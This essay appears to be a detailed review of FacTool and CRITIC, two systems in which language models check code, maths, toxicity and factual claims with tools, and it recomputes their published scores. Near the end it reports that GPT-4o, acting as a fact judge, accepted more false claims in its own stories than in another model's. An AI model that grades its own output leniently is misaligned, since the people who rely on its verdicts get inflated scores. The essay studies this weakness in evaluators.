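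None of these checks shows whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, which Chern and colleagues explicitly leave for future work. If a model cited a real paper on lung cancer for a claim about diabetes, FacTool would return "true" as long as the title, year and authors matched.

### FacTool's code check

To check a program, FacTool first determines what the program should return. It gives a model the original programming task and has it write three test inputs and three solutions. FacTool runs each solution on each input in an interpreter and takes the output that most solutions return for an input as the expected one. It then runs the program being checked and labels it true only if its outputs match the expected ones on all three inputs.

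Chern and colleagues used tasks from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Problem 36 asks how many times the digit 7 appears in the numbers below n that are divisible by 11 or 13. Below 100, the only such numbers containing a 7 are 77, which is divisible by 11, and 78, which is divisible by 13, so the digit appears three times. ChatGPT's program counted the numbers containing a 7 instead of the 7s themselves, so it returned 2.

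When ChatGPT also wrote the inputs and the solutions, the results were as follows.

| Input | Three solutions | Expected output by vote | Program under test | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 200 | 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Two of the three solutions contained the same mistake as the program under test, so the majority answer was wrong and FacTool passed the program. When GPT-4 replaced ChatGPT, all three solutions returned 3 for input 100, and FacTool rejected the program.

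In both cases the interpreter ran every program exactly as written, and the difference came entirely from the solutions used as the standard. An exact tool can therefore make a false verdict look reliable.

A vote helps most if the solutions make their mistakes independently. In that case, if three solutions are each wrong on 20% of inputs, at least two of them are wrong on only 10.4%. But solutions from the same model tend to share mistakes. In problem 79, a function has to convert a number to binary and put "db" at both ends, so 0 should become "db0db". The test inputs included 0, but all three of GPT-4's solutions returned "dbdb" for it, as did the faulty program, so the vote missed the error.

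The opposite happened in problem 64, where the task was to count vowels. ChatGPT's program did not count capital vowels. All three of GPT-4's solutions handled capitals correctly, so a single input such as "Apple" would have exposed the error. But GPT-4's test inputs were "encyclopedia", "rhythm" and "beautiful", all in lowercase, so the program passed.

The counts for all 164 programs are more informative than the F1 scores. (Chern and colleagues list 109 correct and 55 faulty programs in their description of the data, but their scores only fit 111 and 53.)

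| Checker | Faulty programs caught (of 53) | Correct programs rejected (of 111) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check, ChatGPT | 2 | 0 | 81.32 |
| FacTool, ChatGPT | 29 | 12 | 84.62 |
| Self-check, GPT-4 | 20 | 4 | 85.26 |
| FacTool, GPT-4 | 41 | 6 | 92.11 |

ChatGPT's self-check caught only two faulty programs, yet its F1 score was respectable. FacTool caught 29 with the same model, a large improvement that barely shows in the F1 score. FacTool did best with GPT-4, but in that setup a stronger model was checking a weaker model's work. If GPT-4 has already written three solutions good enough to serve as the standard, the user could use one of those instead of ChatGPT's program.

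The "correct" label also means only that a program passed HumanEval's own tests. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), models rewrote 212 changes to open-source projects, and GPT-4o's versions passed the projects' test suites in 124 cases. The researchers read the code and traced it by hand, and found that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code. Some of FacTool's six false alarms with GPT-4 could in principle be real errors that HumanEval's tests missed.

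### Newer ways to test code without a known answer

*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, says that getting the expected outputs of tests right is a central challenge, since model-written tests can match the behavior of faulty code. It recommends reviewing these outputs against specifications or with developers.

Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, report that only 35–51% of the tests that one of Google's Gemma models wrote for a demanding set of programming problems were valid. Their method, ConVerTest, resembles FacTool's check with an extra safeguard. A model writes a test without the expected output, fills in the output several times, and keeps the most frequent version. Separately, it writes several candidate programs and revises each after questioning it. The interpreter runs every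 program on every test, and programs that pass the same tests form a group. Each group then gets a score:

score = number of tests passed × √(number of programs in the group).

A program from the best group becomes the reference, and ConVerTest discards any test that this program fails.

ChatGPT's three solutions to HumanEval problem 36 show how this differs from a simple vote. If the tests' expected outputs are the correct ones, 0, 3 and 6, the two faulty programs pass only the first test and score 1 × √2, or about 1.4. The correct program passes all three and scores 3, so it wins even though it is outnumbered. But if the expected outputs are 0, 2 and 5, the faulty pair scores about 4.2 and the correct program only 1. The method can overcome a wrong majority among the programs only if enough of the tests, which a model also writes, are right.

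ConVerTest increased the share of valid tests by up to 39% over the methods Taherkhani and colleagues compared it with. This supports the idea of using programs and tests to check each other, though FacTool's three solutions and three inputs now look like very few.

Model-written tests also miss bugs in human-written programs far more often than bugs in model-written ones, according to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025). This suggests that models tend to write test inputs that catch the mistakes models make. That is partly in FacTool's favour, since it was meant for model-written programs, but its verdicts on human-written code would deserve less trust.

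### CRITIC's program repair

CRITIC solves maths problems by having the model write a Python program that stores the result in a variable called "answer". The interpreter runs the program and returns an error message or the value of that variable. The model then explains what is wrong with the program and writes a new one. Gou and colleagues allow up to four corrections and stop earlier if the result stays the same for two revisions in a row.

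An error message can show almost exactly what is wrong with a program. In one problem, an avocado tree's harvest in year eight depends on its harvest in year ten. The model's program used the year-ten figure before defining it, and the interpreter reported that the variable was undefined. The model reordered the lines and got the right total of 2,350 fruits.

The value a program returns helps the model find a mistake only if the value looks wrong. In another problem, one party venue costs $200 plus $5 per guest for food, a second costs $25 per guest with food included, and the model has to find how many guests make the costs equal. After the model fixed an error that had produced an error message, its program returned 6.67 guests. The model noticed that the number of guests must be whole, rechecked the formula and reached the right answer, 10. If the wrong formula had happened to give 7,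 the interpreter's output would have given the model no reason to recheck it.

This is what happened with a dance class in which 20% of the students chose contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students chose jazz, and the rest chose hip-hop. The program returned 55% for hip-hop, while the right answer is 60%. The model reasoned that 55 lies between 0 and 100 and declared the code correct. (It then rewrote the program anyway and got 60, so the final answer was right even though the critique was wrong.)

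Getting rid of an error message doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In a problem about making snowballs while some of them melt, the first program ran in an endless loop until the interpreter stopped it. The new program finished without an error but returned 3 hours instead of 5, because it calculated the melting and then left it out of the answer.

Gou and colleagues tested CRITIC on three collections of maths word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and the table-based TabMWP. They also ran a version in which the model revised its program without seeing the interpreter's output. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

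| Model and condition | GSM8K | SVAMP | TabMWP | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first program | 72.5 | 82.0 | 75.0 | |
| ChatGPT, revised without interpreter | 77.0 | 82.0 | 87.0 | 5.5 |
| ChatGPT, revised with interpreter | 78.2 | 83.3 | 89.0 | 7.0 |
| text-davinci-003, first program | 70.1 | 84.0 | 64.6 | |
| text-davinci-003, revised without interpreter | 68.3 | 80.7 | 84.9 | 5.1 |
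| text-davinci-003, revised with interpreter | 72.2 | 80.7 | 87.6 | 7.3 |

CRITIC improved ChatGPT's results by 7.0 points, as the paper's introduction correctly states. But ChatGPT gained 5.5 points without the interpreter, so the tool accounts for only 1.5 points, or about a fifth of the total. The other 5.5 points came from revising answers using a prompt with worked examples of good critiques, and most of that gain was on TabMWP.

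The evidence for the interpreter is somewhat stronger with the older model, text-davinci-003. On GSM8K, the model lost 1.8 points when it revised without the interpreter and gained 2.1 with it. On SVAMP, however, it lost 3.3 points either way. Gou and colleagues conclude that correction without execution feedback is "limited and unstable". The results support "unstable", but "limited" is a poor description of gains of 12 and 20 points on TabMWP.

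CRITIC's error analysis helps explain why the interpreter added so little. ChatGPT's first programs failed on 363 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, but only 21 of these programs produced an error message. Another 61 returned an unreasonable value, such as a negative number of pizza slices, and the other 281 returned plausible but wrong answers. CRITIC corrected 57% of the unreasonable values but only 27% of the plausible ones. It also corrected just 7 of the 21 programs with error messages, presumably because a program that no longer crashes can still contain a wrong formula. Across all 1,319 problems, it corrected 117 wrong answers but made 41 right ones wrong.

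FacTool's arithmetic check and CRITIC's repair therefore both miss mistakes where a model misunderstands the problem but calculates correctly, because running the calculation reveals no error. FacTool's code check can catch such a mistake when the separately written solutions don't share it. CRITIC could do something similar by having the model solve the problem several times and revise when the answers disagree.

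### Toxicity

CRITIC checks for offensive text with Perspective API, which rates a text for overall toxicity and for attributes such as insult or threat. It turns the highest of these ratings into a critique, such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The model then writes a different text, up to four times, and stops when overall toxicity falls below 10%.

Gou and colleagues tested CRITIC on 1,000 harmless openings that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models, generating 25 continuations for each. With ChatGPT, the probability that at least one of the 25 scored above 50% for toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.040 after correction with CRITIC. When ChatGPT rated the toxicity itself, the probability rose to 0.223 instead.

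The comparison is less fair than it looks because Perspective API supplied both the feedback and the final score, which gives an advantage to a model that receives its ratings. The experiment shows that ChatGPT can use these ratings to produce text that scores lower. Finding out whether readers would also consider the new text less offensive would require human judges or at least a different scorer.

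One of Gou and colleagues' failure cases shows that a revision can lower the toxicity score while making the text nonsensical. The revision changed "was killed", in a text about a man's death, to "was down it". The score fell from 0.339 to 0.255, which the experiment's log recorded as a reduction in toxicity.

### Where the 2023 benchmarks stand

Leading models now solve nearly all the problems in HumanEval and GSM8K, so the scores in both papers are a poor guide to how often a current model needs correcting. Old benchmarks also leak into training data. A model that remembers a HumanEval solution would do well both at writing the program and at writing FacTool's three reference solutions, so a test on HumanEval would overstate how well the check works on new code. Taherkhani and colleagues used Less Basic Python Problems, a newer set of 161 problems written by hand because HumanEval had leaked.

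Knowing the right answer is still difficult with newer benchmarks. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* found that the tests in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, miss some errors and so overestimate the quality of model-written solutions.

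## Judging factual claims against search results

To check a factual claim, FacTool searches Google, then has ChatGPT or GPT-4 read the returned snippets and decide whether the claim is true. Arithmetic doesn't need this second step, because Python prints whether the calculation is correct.

### The verdict step

FacTool puts each claim into a prompt together with the snippets from its two searches. The model must reply with its reasoning, any factual error it found, a corrected version of the claim, and a label of true or false. The label comes last so the model writes out its reasoning before choosing. FacTool labels the whole response false if any claim in it is false.

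The wording of the prompt favours "true". The model must judge whether the claim contains any factual errors, using the evidence "if needed". It must give several pieces of evidence for a verdict of "false", but need not give any for "true". Taken literally, these instructions would let a claim pass even if Google returned nothing useful about it, although the paper defines factuality as support by evidence. Similarly, GPT-4 labelled as true the claim that people all over the world enjoy fortune cookies, which Chern and colleagues had labelled false. GPT-4 wrote that the evidence did not mention this explicitly, but noted that three billion of the cookies are made worldwide each year.

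Having only two labels, by contrast, pushes the model toward labeling claims false. In several of the paper's examples, the model calls a claim "almost factual", "partially factual" or "mostly in line" with the evidence, and then labels it false. The order of the fields may contribute, because a model that has just described an error is unlikely to then write "true".

### The test and its headline score

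Chern and colleagues tested FacTool on 50 ChatGPT responses. The prompts came from sources such as the question site Quora and TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. ChatGPT extracted 233 claims from the responses, and the researchers labelled 177 true and 56 false. Twenty-seven responses contained at least one false claim.

The comparison was a self-check by the same model, in one version with three worked examples and in the other with none.

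FacTool running on GPT-4 had the highest F1, 89.09, compared with 86.61 for GPT-4's better self-check. With ChatGPT, FacTool scored 81.25, lower than the 84.88 for the self-check without examples. Going by these numbers, searching makes GPT-4 slightly better at judging claims and ChatGPT worse.

But the F1 here treats true claims as the positive class, and most of the claims are true. A checker that labels all 233 claims true has a precision of 76.0% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 86.3. It catches no false claims, yet it scores higher than four of the six checkers that Chern and colleagues tested, including FacTool with ChatGPT, and only 0.3 points lower than GPT-4's better self-check. *Loki* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports the same baseline for these claims, along with its F1 of zero for the "false" label.

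### What the counts show

The published percentages are precise enough to recover the underlying claim counts. FacTool with GPT-4 had a recall of 85.31%, so it accepted 151 of the 177 true claims and rejected 26. Its precision was 93.21%, so it accepted 162 claims in total, 11 of them false. It therefore caught 45 of the 56 false claims. The same arithmetic works for the other checkers, and the resulting counts reproduce the paper's accuracy figures exactly.

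| Checker | False claims caught (of 56) | True claims rejected (of 177) | F1, true claims as positive | F1, false claims as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 86.3 | 0 |
| Self-check, ChatGPT, no examples | 16 | 17 | 84.9 | 36.0 |
| Self-check, ChatGPT, three examples | 18 | 33 | 80.2 | 33.6 |
| FacTool, ChatGPT | 43 | 47 | 81.3 | 58.9 |
| Self-check, GPT-4, no examples | 30 | 27 | 85.0 | 53.1 |
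| Self-check, GPT-4, three examples | 34 | 25 | 86.6 | 59.1 |
| FacTool, GPT-4 | 45 | 26 | 89.1 | 70.9 |

With search, GPT-4 caught 11 more errors than with the better self-check and raised one more false alarm. This is a much clearer improvement than the 2.5-point gain in F1 suggests.

The ChatGPT results look like a contradiction, because FacTool caught 43 false claims to the self-check's 16 and still had the lower F1. The formula explains it. If A is the number of true claims accepted, M the number of false claims missed and R the number of true claims rejected, then

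F1 = 2A / (2A + M + R).

This formula does not include the number of false claims caught, so catching one affects the score only by reducing M. For the self-check, A is 160, M is 40 and R is 17, which gives 320/377, or 84.9%. For FacTool, A is 130, M is 13 and R is 47, which gives 260/320, or 81.3%. FacTool caught 27 more errors but rejected 30 more true claims. Rejecting a true claim lowers the score slightly more than missing an error does, because it reduces A as well as increasing R.

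Most users would probably consider a missed error worse than a false alarm. FacTool is the better choice for anyone who considers it at least 1.2 times as bad. With search, the same model found almost three times as many errors as it did in the self-check, and its flags were about as reliable: 43 of FacTool's 90 rejections were right, compared with 16 of the self-check's 33.

Chern and colleagues write that self-checks label claims true "considerably more frequently" than FacTool does. This holds for ChatGPT, whose self-check without examples accepted 200 claims, while FacTool accepted 143. For GPT-4 the difference is small, as the better self-check accepted 174 claims and FacTool accepted 162. Searching made GPT-4 only slightly stricter and mainly helped it reject the right claims.

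*OpenFactCheck* (2024), which tested several checkers on three sets of claims including this one, reports that false claims are consistently harder for them to judge than true ones. Part of any such gap in F1 comes from false claims being rarer. FacTool with GPT-4 handled the two kinds almost equally well, accepting 85% of the true claims and rejecting 80% of the false ones, yet its F1 is 89 for the "true" label and 71 for "false". The 26 true claims it wrongly rejected count as errors in both scores, but they lower the "false" score more because it correctly rejected only 45 false claims, compared with the 151 true claims it correctly accepted.

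### Whole responses

When judging whole responses, FacTool with GPT-4 flagged 25 of the 27 that contained an error, but also 9 of the 23 that were entirely true. GPT-4's self-check with three examples flagged 20 of the responses with errors and 11 of the true ones. Of the 16 responses that passed FacTool, 14 were entirely true, so a response that passes is fairly trustworthy. However, a good response has a substantial chance of failing.

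Here too, a response counts as false if FacTool judges any of its claims false, so false alarms are more common for whole responses than for single claims. If FacTool's mistakes were independent, an entirely true response of average length would have about a 48% chance of passing. In fact, 14 of the 23 entirely true responses (61%) passed. The false alarms may have clustered in a few responses, or the entirely true responses may have been shorter than average.

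The response-level scores for GPT-4's self-check without examples are hard to reconcile with the rule. The self-check rejected 57 claims, but these scores imply that it flagged only six responses. Those six would need an average of nearly ten rejected claims each, about twice the number of claims in a typical response. The scores may have been calculated differently. They make the self-check look very lenient towards whole responses, and are best ignored.

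### Mistakes with the right evidence at hand

Chern and colleagues examined individual cases and concluded that FacTool did poorly with ChatGPT mainly because ChatGPT reasoned badly about adequate evidence. Their example is the true claim that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States. The search found a snippet crediting a Japanese man, Makoto Hagiwara, who made the cookies in San Francisco in 1914. ChatGPT wrote that the cookie was not invented in the United States, cited Hagiwara in San Francisco as its reason, and added that the evidence supported this. It may have mistaken the inventor's nationality for the place of invention.

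ChatGPT also wrongly flagged the claim "Sonia Sotomayor is a female US Supreme Court justice". It agreed that she is, but called the text only partially factual because it didn't mention that she was the first Latina on the court. Leaving out a detail doesn't make a true statement false, and almost any short claim would fail by this standard. FacTool deliberately splits responses into short claims, so a model that confuses incomplete with false is especially badly suited to this step.

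GPT-4 made such mistakes too. For the false claim that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, the snippets gave densities of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre for Jupiter and 0.687 for Saturn, and one listed Saturn as the least dense planet. GPT-4 cited both facts and concluded that they supported the claim.

A correct label doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, either. FacTool with GPT-4 rightly rejected the claim that 26.9% of people in Ireland are obese. One snippet gave an obesity rate of 23% and another gave 18%. GPT-4 wrote that the first snippet contained no clear figure for obesity and relied on the second. Since neither figure was 26.9%, the oversight didn't affect the label, but it could have affected the correction that FacTool also asks for. (Choosing between sources that disagree is a harder problem, and the verdict prompt only warns the model that it may arise.)

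Better searching would not have prevented ChatGPT's mistakes about fortune cookies or Sotomayor, because the necessary facts were already in the prompt. Replacing ChatGPT with GPT-4 reduced false alarms from 47 to 26 but barely changed the number of errors caught, from 43 to 45. GPT-4 also wrote the search queries, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better reading from that of better searching. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if both versions usually found the relevant facts and GPT-4 read them better.

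### When few claims are false

In this test, 24% of the claims were false. FacTool with GPT-4 rejected 71 claims, of which 45 (63%) were false. As with citations, that percentage falls quickly when errors are rarer.

Suppose FacTool checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 (5%) are false, and makes errors at the same rates as before. It would reject about 40 of the false claims (80.4%) and about 140 of the 950 true ones (14.7%). Only about 22% of the 180 claims it rejects would actually be false.

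A rate of 5% is realistic for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 4.5% of claims were incorrect for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers (*Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*). For o3, an earlier reasoning model, the share was 12.7%. At that rate, about 44% of FacTool's alarms would be correct. On three public tests of factual answers, gpt-5-thinking had a rate of 1% or less (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). At 1%, roughly one alarm in twenty would be correct.

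The calculation assumes that the error rates from 2023 still apply, and they might not. A current model would probably read the snippets better than GPT-4 did, but the few mistakes a strong model still makes may be harder to detect than ChatGPT's were. If 5% of claims are false and a checker catches 80% of them, half of its alarms will be correct only if it rejects no more than 4.2% of true claims, which is less than a third of FacTool's rate.

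Even if only 22% of flagged claims are false, the flags are useful to a person who reviews them. In the example, a flagged claim is more than four times as likely to be false as an average one, and only about 1% of the claims that pass are false. But applying FacTool's corrections automatically would be risky. The model has to propose a correction for every claim it rejects, so it would rewrite about 140 true statements to fix at most 40 false ones.

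The same error rates distort the results when FacTool grades other systems. Chern and colleagues used it with GPT-4 as a "golden evaluator" of five chatbots, treating its verdicts as the truth. Each chatbot answered 60 prompts, half of them factual questions, and GPT-4 came first with a weighted claim accuracy of 75.6%, ahead of ChatGPT with 68.6%. At the error rates measured on the 233 claims, a chatbot would score 85% if all its factual claims were true and 20% if they were all false, so differences between chatbots would shrink to about two thirds of their real size. The ranking could still be correct if FacTool made errors equally often for every chatbot, but GPT-4 was judging its own answers too, and it may be more likely to accept mistakes that it would make itself.

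### How much weight the test can bear

The results are based on 56 false claims. If these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught would be about 68% to 89% for FacTool with GPT-4 and about 48% to 72% for GPT-4's better self-check. The uncertainty is larger than this because claims from the same response are often right or wrong together. *EMULATE* (Hong, Luo and Wan, 2025), which used the same claims and two other sets, lists the small size of the sets and the shortage of false claims among its limitations.

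The labels are another weak point. Chern and colleagues labelled the claims collectively, and the paper gives no measure of how often they disagreed. Two of their examples suggest that they did not apply one standard to correctly rounded numbers. They labelled as false the claim that the artwork "Everydays" sold for $69 million, because the price was $69.3 million, and counted FacTool's rejection of it as a success in checking precise statistics. FacTool also rejected the claim that Jupiter has a density of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre, where one snippet gave 1.326, but they counted this rejection as an error.

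If the $69 million claim had been labeled true, FacTool with GPT-4 would have caught 44 of 55 false claims with 27 false alarms. One label changes little, but FacTool's whole advantage over the self-check is 11 claims, so a few similar decisions could matter. *FIRE* (2024) lists possibly wrong labels among the reasons checkers fail on three test sets, one of them FacTool's. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), annotators reviewed fact-checking benchmarks, corrected wrong labels and moved ambiguous examples to a separate collection. The $69 million claim seems to belong in such a collection, because its price is rounded to the nearest million.

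### CRITIC's own detection test

CRITIC normally rewrites answers, but Gou and colleagues also tested how well it detects wrong ones. ChatGPT answered 500 questions from each of AmbigNQ, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. It then searched, wrote a critique of its answer and rated the answer (A) absolutely correct, (B) probably correct, (C) probably wrong or (D) absolutely wrong.

Instead of recording only the chosen option, the program reads off the probability that the model assigns to each letter. The confidence score is

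(4 × p(A) + 3 × p(B) + 2 × p(C) + 1 × p(D)) / 10.

For example, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 give a score of 0.348. The scale runs only from 0.1 to 0.4, so the score is not the probability that the answer is right. This doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

The options let the model express doubt, which FacTool's two labels do not. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the question is who started the Ig Nobel Prize, a parody of the Nobel Prize, and the proposed answer is Harvard University. The search finds only that two Harvard-Radcliffe student societies co-sponsor the prize, so the verdict is "probably correct".

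Gou and colleagues compared CRITIC with several ways of measuring ChatGPT's confidence without tools. Self-Eval, the self-check described earlier, uses the probability of the option "True" as the confidence. Self-consistency measures how well 20 sampled answers agree with the original. A third method uses the probability of the answer's least certain token.

| Method (AUROC) | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
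|---|---|---|---|
| CRITIC, with search | 0.810 | 0.818 | 0.831 |
| Self-consistency | 0.760 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Least certain token | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Self-Eval | 0.668 | 0.731 | 0.713 |

CRITIC clearly outperformed Self-Eval on all three sets. Its accuracy was higher too, at 73.0% on AmbigNQ, 88.2% on TriviaQA and 76.5% on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, however, that was only nine more correct decisions in 500 questions than accepting every answer would have given. (The paper gives the accept-everything baseline an AUROC of 0. A checker with the same confidence in every answer should get 0.5, since all its pairs are ties.)

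Gou and colleagues write that CRITIC outperformed all previous estimation methods, but on HotpotQA it only tied with self-consistency. HotpotQA's questions require several facts, and a model that has to guess one of them may well give a different answer each time. Disagreement between samples would then be a good sign of error. Self-consistency can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If ChatGPT always named the fire chief who had retired in 2021, all 20 samples would agree, and only a search could reveal the mistake.

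However, CRITIC would have lost points on the test for doubting that answer. Gou and colleagues counted an answer as right if its word-overlap F1 with the reference exceeded 0.6. The reference was just as outdated, so the retired chief's name counted as right.

Such problems were common on HotpotQA. Gou and colleagues reviewed a sample of cases by hand and found that 29% of the first answers scored as wrong were acceptable, 20% because they were correct but didn't match the reference and 9% because the reference itself was wrong. Since the automatic scoring marked 59.1% of all first answers wrong, it would have misjudged about 17% of the questions. A perfect judge would then score only about 83% on this test, so CRITIC's 76.5% is better than it looks. The estimate is rough because the sample was small.

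### Why the two sets of results can't be ranked

CRITIC's 0.831 and FacTool's 89.09 can't be compared to judge which system detects errors better, because they measure different things and the two systems use different definitions of an error.

In one of CRITIC's worked examples, the question is whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. The proposed answer is *Arthur's Magazine*, because it started in 1892 and *First for Women* in 1994. The search shows that the real years were 1844 and 1989. The order is right even though both dates are wrong, and the example ends with the verdict "absolutely correct". FacTool would extract the two dates as claims and should reject both. It would then mark the response false, and both verdicts are correct under their own system's rules.

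F1 scores also can't be compared across datasets, because F1 depends on the share of true items. A checker that labels every item true would score 86.3 on FacTool's claims, 93 on CRITIC's TriviaQA data and 58 on its HotpotQA data.

AUROC doesn't have this weakness, and it can be calculated for FacTool. For a checker that answers only yes or no, it equals the average of the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims rejected. This comes to 0.828 for FacTool with GPT-4 and 0.751 with ChatGPT. The GPT-4 figure is close to CRITIC's scores, but CRITIC used ChatGPT, a weaker model. FacTool's ChatGPT figure is below CRITIC's scores on all three sets, but yes-or-no answers usually give a lower AUROC than graded scores because they can't rank one accepted claim above another. The questions, snippets and labelling also differed, so neither comparison shows which method is better.

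Comparisons within each paper are safer because the data stay the same and only the method changes. By the same calculation, the better of ChatGPT's self-checks on FacTool's claims has an AUROC of 0.595, against 0.751 with search results. For GPT-4, the figures are 0.733 and 0.828. CRITIC leads Self-Eval by 0.087 to 0.142. In both papers, a model separates true from false noticeably better when it reads search results than when it judges from memory.

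## Independent tests of FacTool and its successors

When Chern and colleagues used FacTool to rank five chatbots on 60 prompts, GPT-4 both powered the checker and came first.

| Chatbot | Weighted claim accuracy | Responses judged true (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.6% | 26 |
| ChatGPT | 68.6% | 22 |
| Claude-v1 | 64.0% | 16 |
| Bard | 61.2% | 20 |
| Vicuna-13B | 50.4% | 13 |

GPT-4 leads ChatGPT by four responses, which could easily be chance with only 60 prompts. The order of Claude and Bard depends on the measure. The gap between GPT-4 and Vicuna, a small open model, is too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts.

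Using more prompts wouldn't remove the problem of GPT-4 evaluating its own output. The problem is most obvious for the ten programming prompts, because GPT-4's programs were more likely than Vicuna's to share mistakes with the GPT-4 solutions that FacTool used as its standard.

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, give some evidence that a model can go easy on its own text when judging facts too. They had GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 write 92 news stories from prompts that contained false details, then had each model judge the claims in its own stories and the other's without a search engine. GPT-4o accepted 29 of the 532 false claims in its own stories, but only 8 of the 537 in GLM-4's. GLM-4 accepted 8 of the 532 in GPT-4o's stories, although it also declined to judge more of them. It accepted about as many in its own stories, 10 of the 537. GPT-4o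 therefore seems to have been easier on its own text, but this doesn't happen with every model.

*OpenFactCheck* avoided self-grading by using FacTool with GPT-3.5 to rate GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. GPT-4 came first again, which makes its first place in the earlier ranking more believable. FacTool accepted 89% to 94% of the models' claims, but in the same paper's tests on human-labelled claims, it accepted only 59% to 74% of the true ones. At those rates, a model that made no mistakes would score at most 74%. Either the claims in the ranking were much easier to check or FacTool behaved differently, so the 89% to 94% can't be read as the share of claims that were true.

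### Tests on human-labelled claims

*Factcheck-Bench* was a harder test than FacTool's own. Its researchers selected ChatGPT responses that probably contained errors, and ten annotators working in pairs labelled the claims in 94 of them. Of the 661 claims worth checking, the annotators judged 472 true and 159 false, and could not settle the other 30.

*OpenFactCheck* added FacTool's 233 claims and 532 world-knowledge claims from another benchmark, FELM. Li and colleagues then compared FacTool with their own checker, Loki, using the same model and search service for both. The three papers share authors and reprint some results, so they are not independent confirmations. All three gave the checkers ready-made claims, so none tested FacTool's claim extraction step.

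The table shows the percentage of false claims each checker caught, then the percentage of true claims it wrongly rejected. FActScore looks up claims in Wikipedia, Perplexity is a commercial search service that answers with a language model, and Factcheck-GPT is the Factcheck-Bench team's own checker.

| Checker and model | Factcheck-Bench | FacTool's claims | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool, GPT-3.5 | 62 / 26 | 84 / 41 | 54 / 38 |
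| FacTool, GPT-4o | 87 / 42 | 77 / 31 | not tested |
| Loki, GPT-4o | 64 / 17 | 70 / 20 | not tested |
| Factcheck-GPT, GPT-4 Turbo | 80 / 29 | 63 / 12 | 44 / 13 |
| FActScore, GPT-3.5 | 60 / 33 | 59 / 42 | 43 / 29 |
| Perplexity | 76 / 27 | 38 / 12 | 31 / 18 |

*Factcheck-Bench* concludes that FacTool, FActScore and Perplexity struggle to identify false claims. With GPT-3.5, FacTool had an F1 of 0.81 for true claims and 0.46 for false ones. On FELM it scored 0.69 and 0.43, and labelling every FELM claim false would also have scored 0.43 on the false ones. As in FacTool's original test, part of the gap arises because false claims are rarer. On the claims in FacTool's own dataset, the GPT-3.5 version recognised a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones, and its main fault was rejecting too many true claims.

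Factcheck-GPT had the best F1 for false claims on Factcheck-Bench, at 0.63 against 0.53 for Perplexity, but the comparison doesn't look fair. The published scores imply that about 28% of the claims used to score Factcheck-GPT were false, compared with only 19% or 20% for the other checkers in the same paper. When more of the claims are false, a checker's rejections are more likely to be right, which raises its F1. If Factcheck-GPT had been tested on the others' mix of claims, and had still rejected the same share of false claims and the same share of true ones, its F1 would have been about 0.53, level with Perplexity.

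In a comparison on Factcheck-Bench, Loki had a higher F1 than FacTool for true claims, 0.84 to 0.71, but the two were almost tied for false claims, at 0.63 and 0.61. However, Li and colleagues count 206 false claims in the benchmark, which equals the 159 false claims plus the 47 that were unresolved, opinions or not claims at all. This count affected both checkers equally.

Li and colleagues take such results as evidence that Loki's design works better. I̶t mostly looks more lenient.

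On Factcheck-Bench, Loki wrongly rejected far fewer true claims than FacTool but missed far more false ones. The average of the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims caught was 0.735 for Loki and 0.725 for FacTool. On FacTool's claims, the average was 0.75 for Loki and 0.73 for FacTool. Loki produces a score between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues counted a claim as true if its score was at least 0.8. A different cut-off would have changed Loki's balance between the two kinds of error, whereas FacTool has no cut-off to adjust.

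FacTool also did worse in this rerun than in its original test. With GPT-4o it rejected about 55 of the 177 true claims, compared with 26 with GPT-4 in 2023. Google's results had changed since then, some labels may have gone out of date, and a prompt written for one model may work less well with another. The published scores don't show which of these contributed to the drop.

### Why false claims are hard to catch

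Factcheck-Bench's annotators first saw evidence from an automatic search and looked for more if they couldn't decide whether a claim was true. The search had not found enough evidence even for a human to decide on 76 of the 159 false claims (48%), compared with 125 of the 472 true ones (26%).

This makes sense because a true claim often appears almost word for word on a web page, while a claim about an invented award or meeting may have no page that contradicts it. FacTool still has to label that claim true or false.

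Yao and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave GPT-4o search results for the 697 claims in its own news stories. Unlike FacTool, GPT-4o could decline to judge a claim.

| GPT-4o's verdicts | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on false claims | 38% | 70% |
| Correct on true claims | 87% | 67% |
| No verdict, all claims | 45% | 16% |
| Wrong, all claims | 5% | 13% |

The correct verdicts exclude a few that came with wrong reasoning. Searching nearly doubled the share of false claims that GPT-4o identified, but made it worse at recognising true ones. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 10 to empty results and 27 to faulty reasoning. In FacTool's original test, Chern and colleagues had blamed errors mainly on ChatGPT's reasoning. Invented local news is harder to look up than the general-knowledge questions in that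 test, so each explanation could be right for its own data.

### What a check costs

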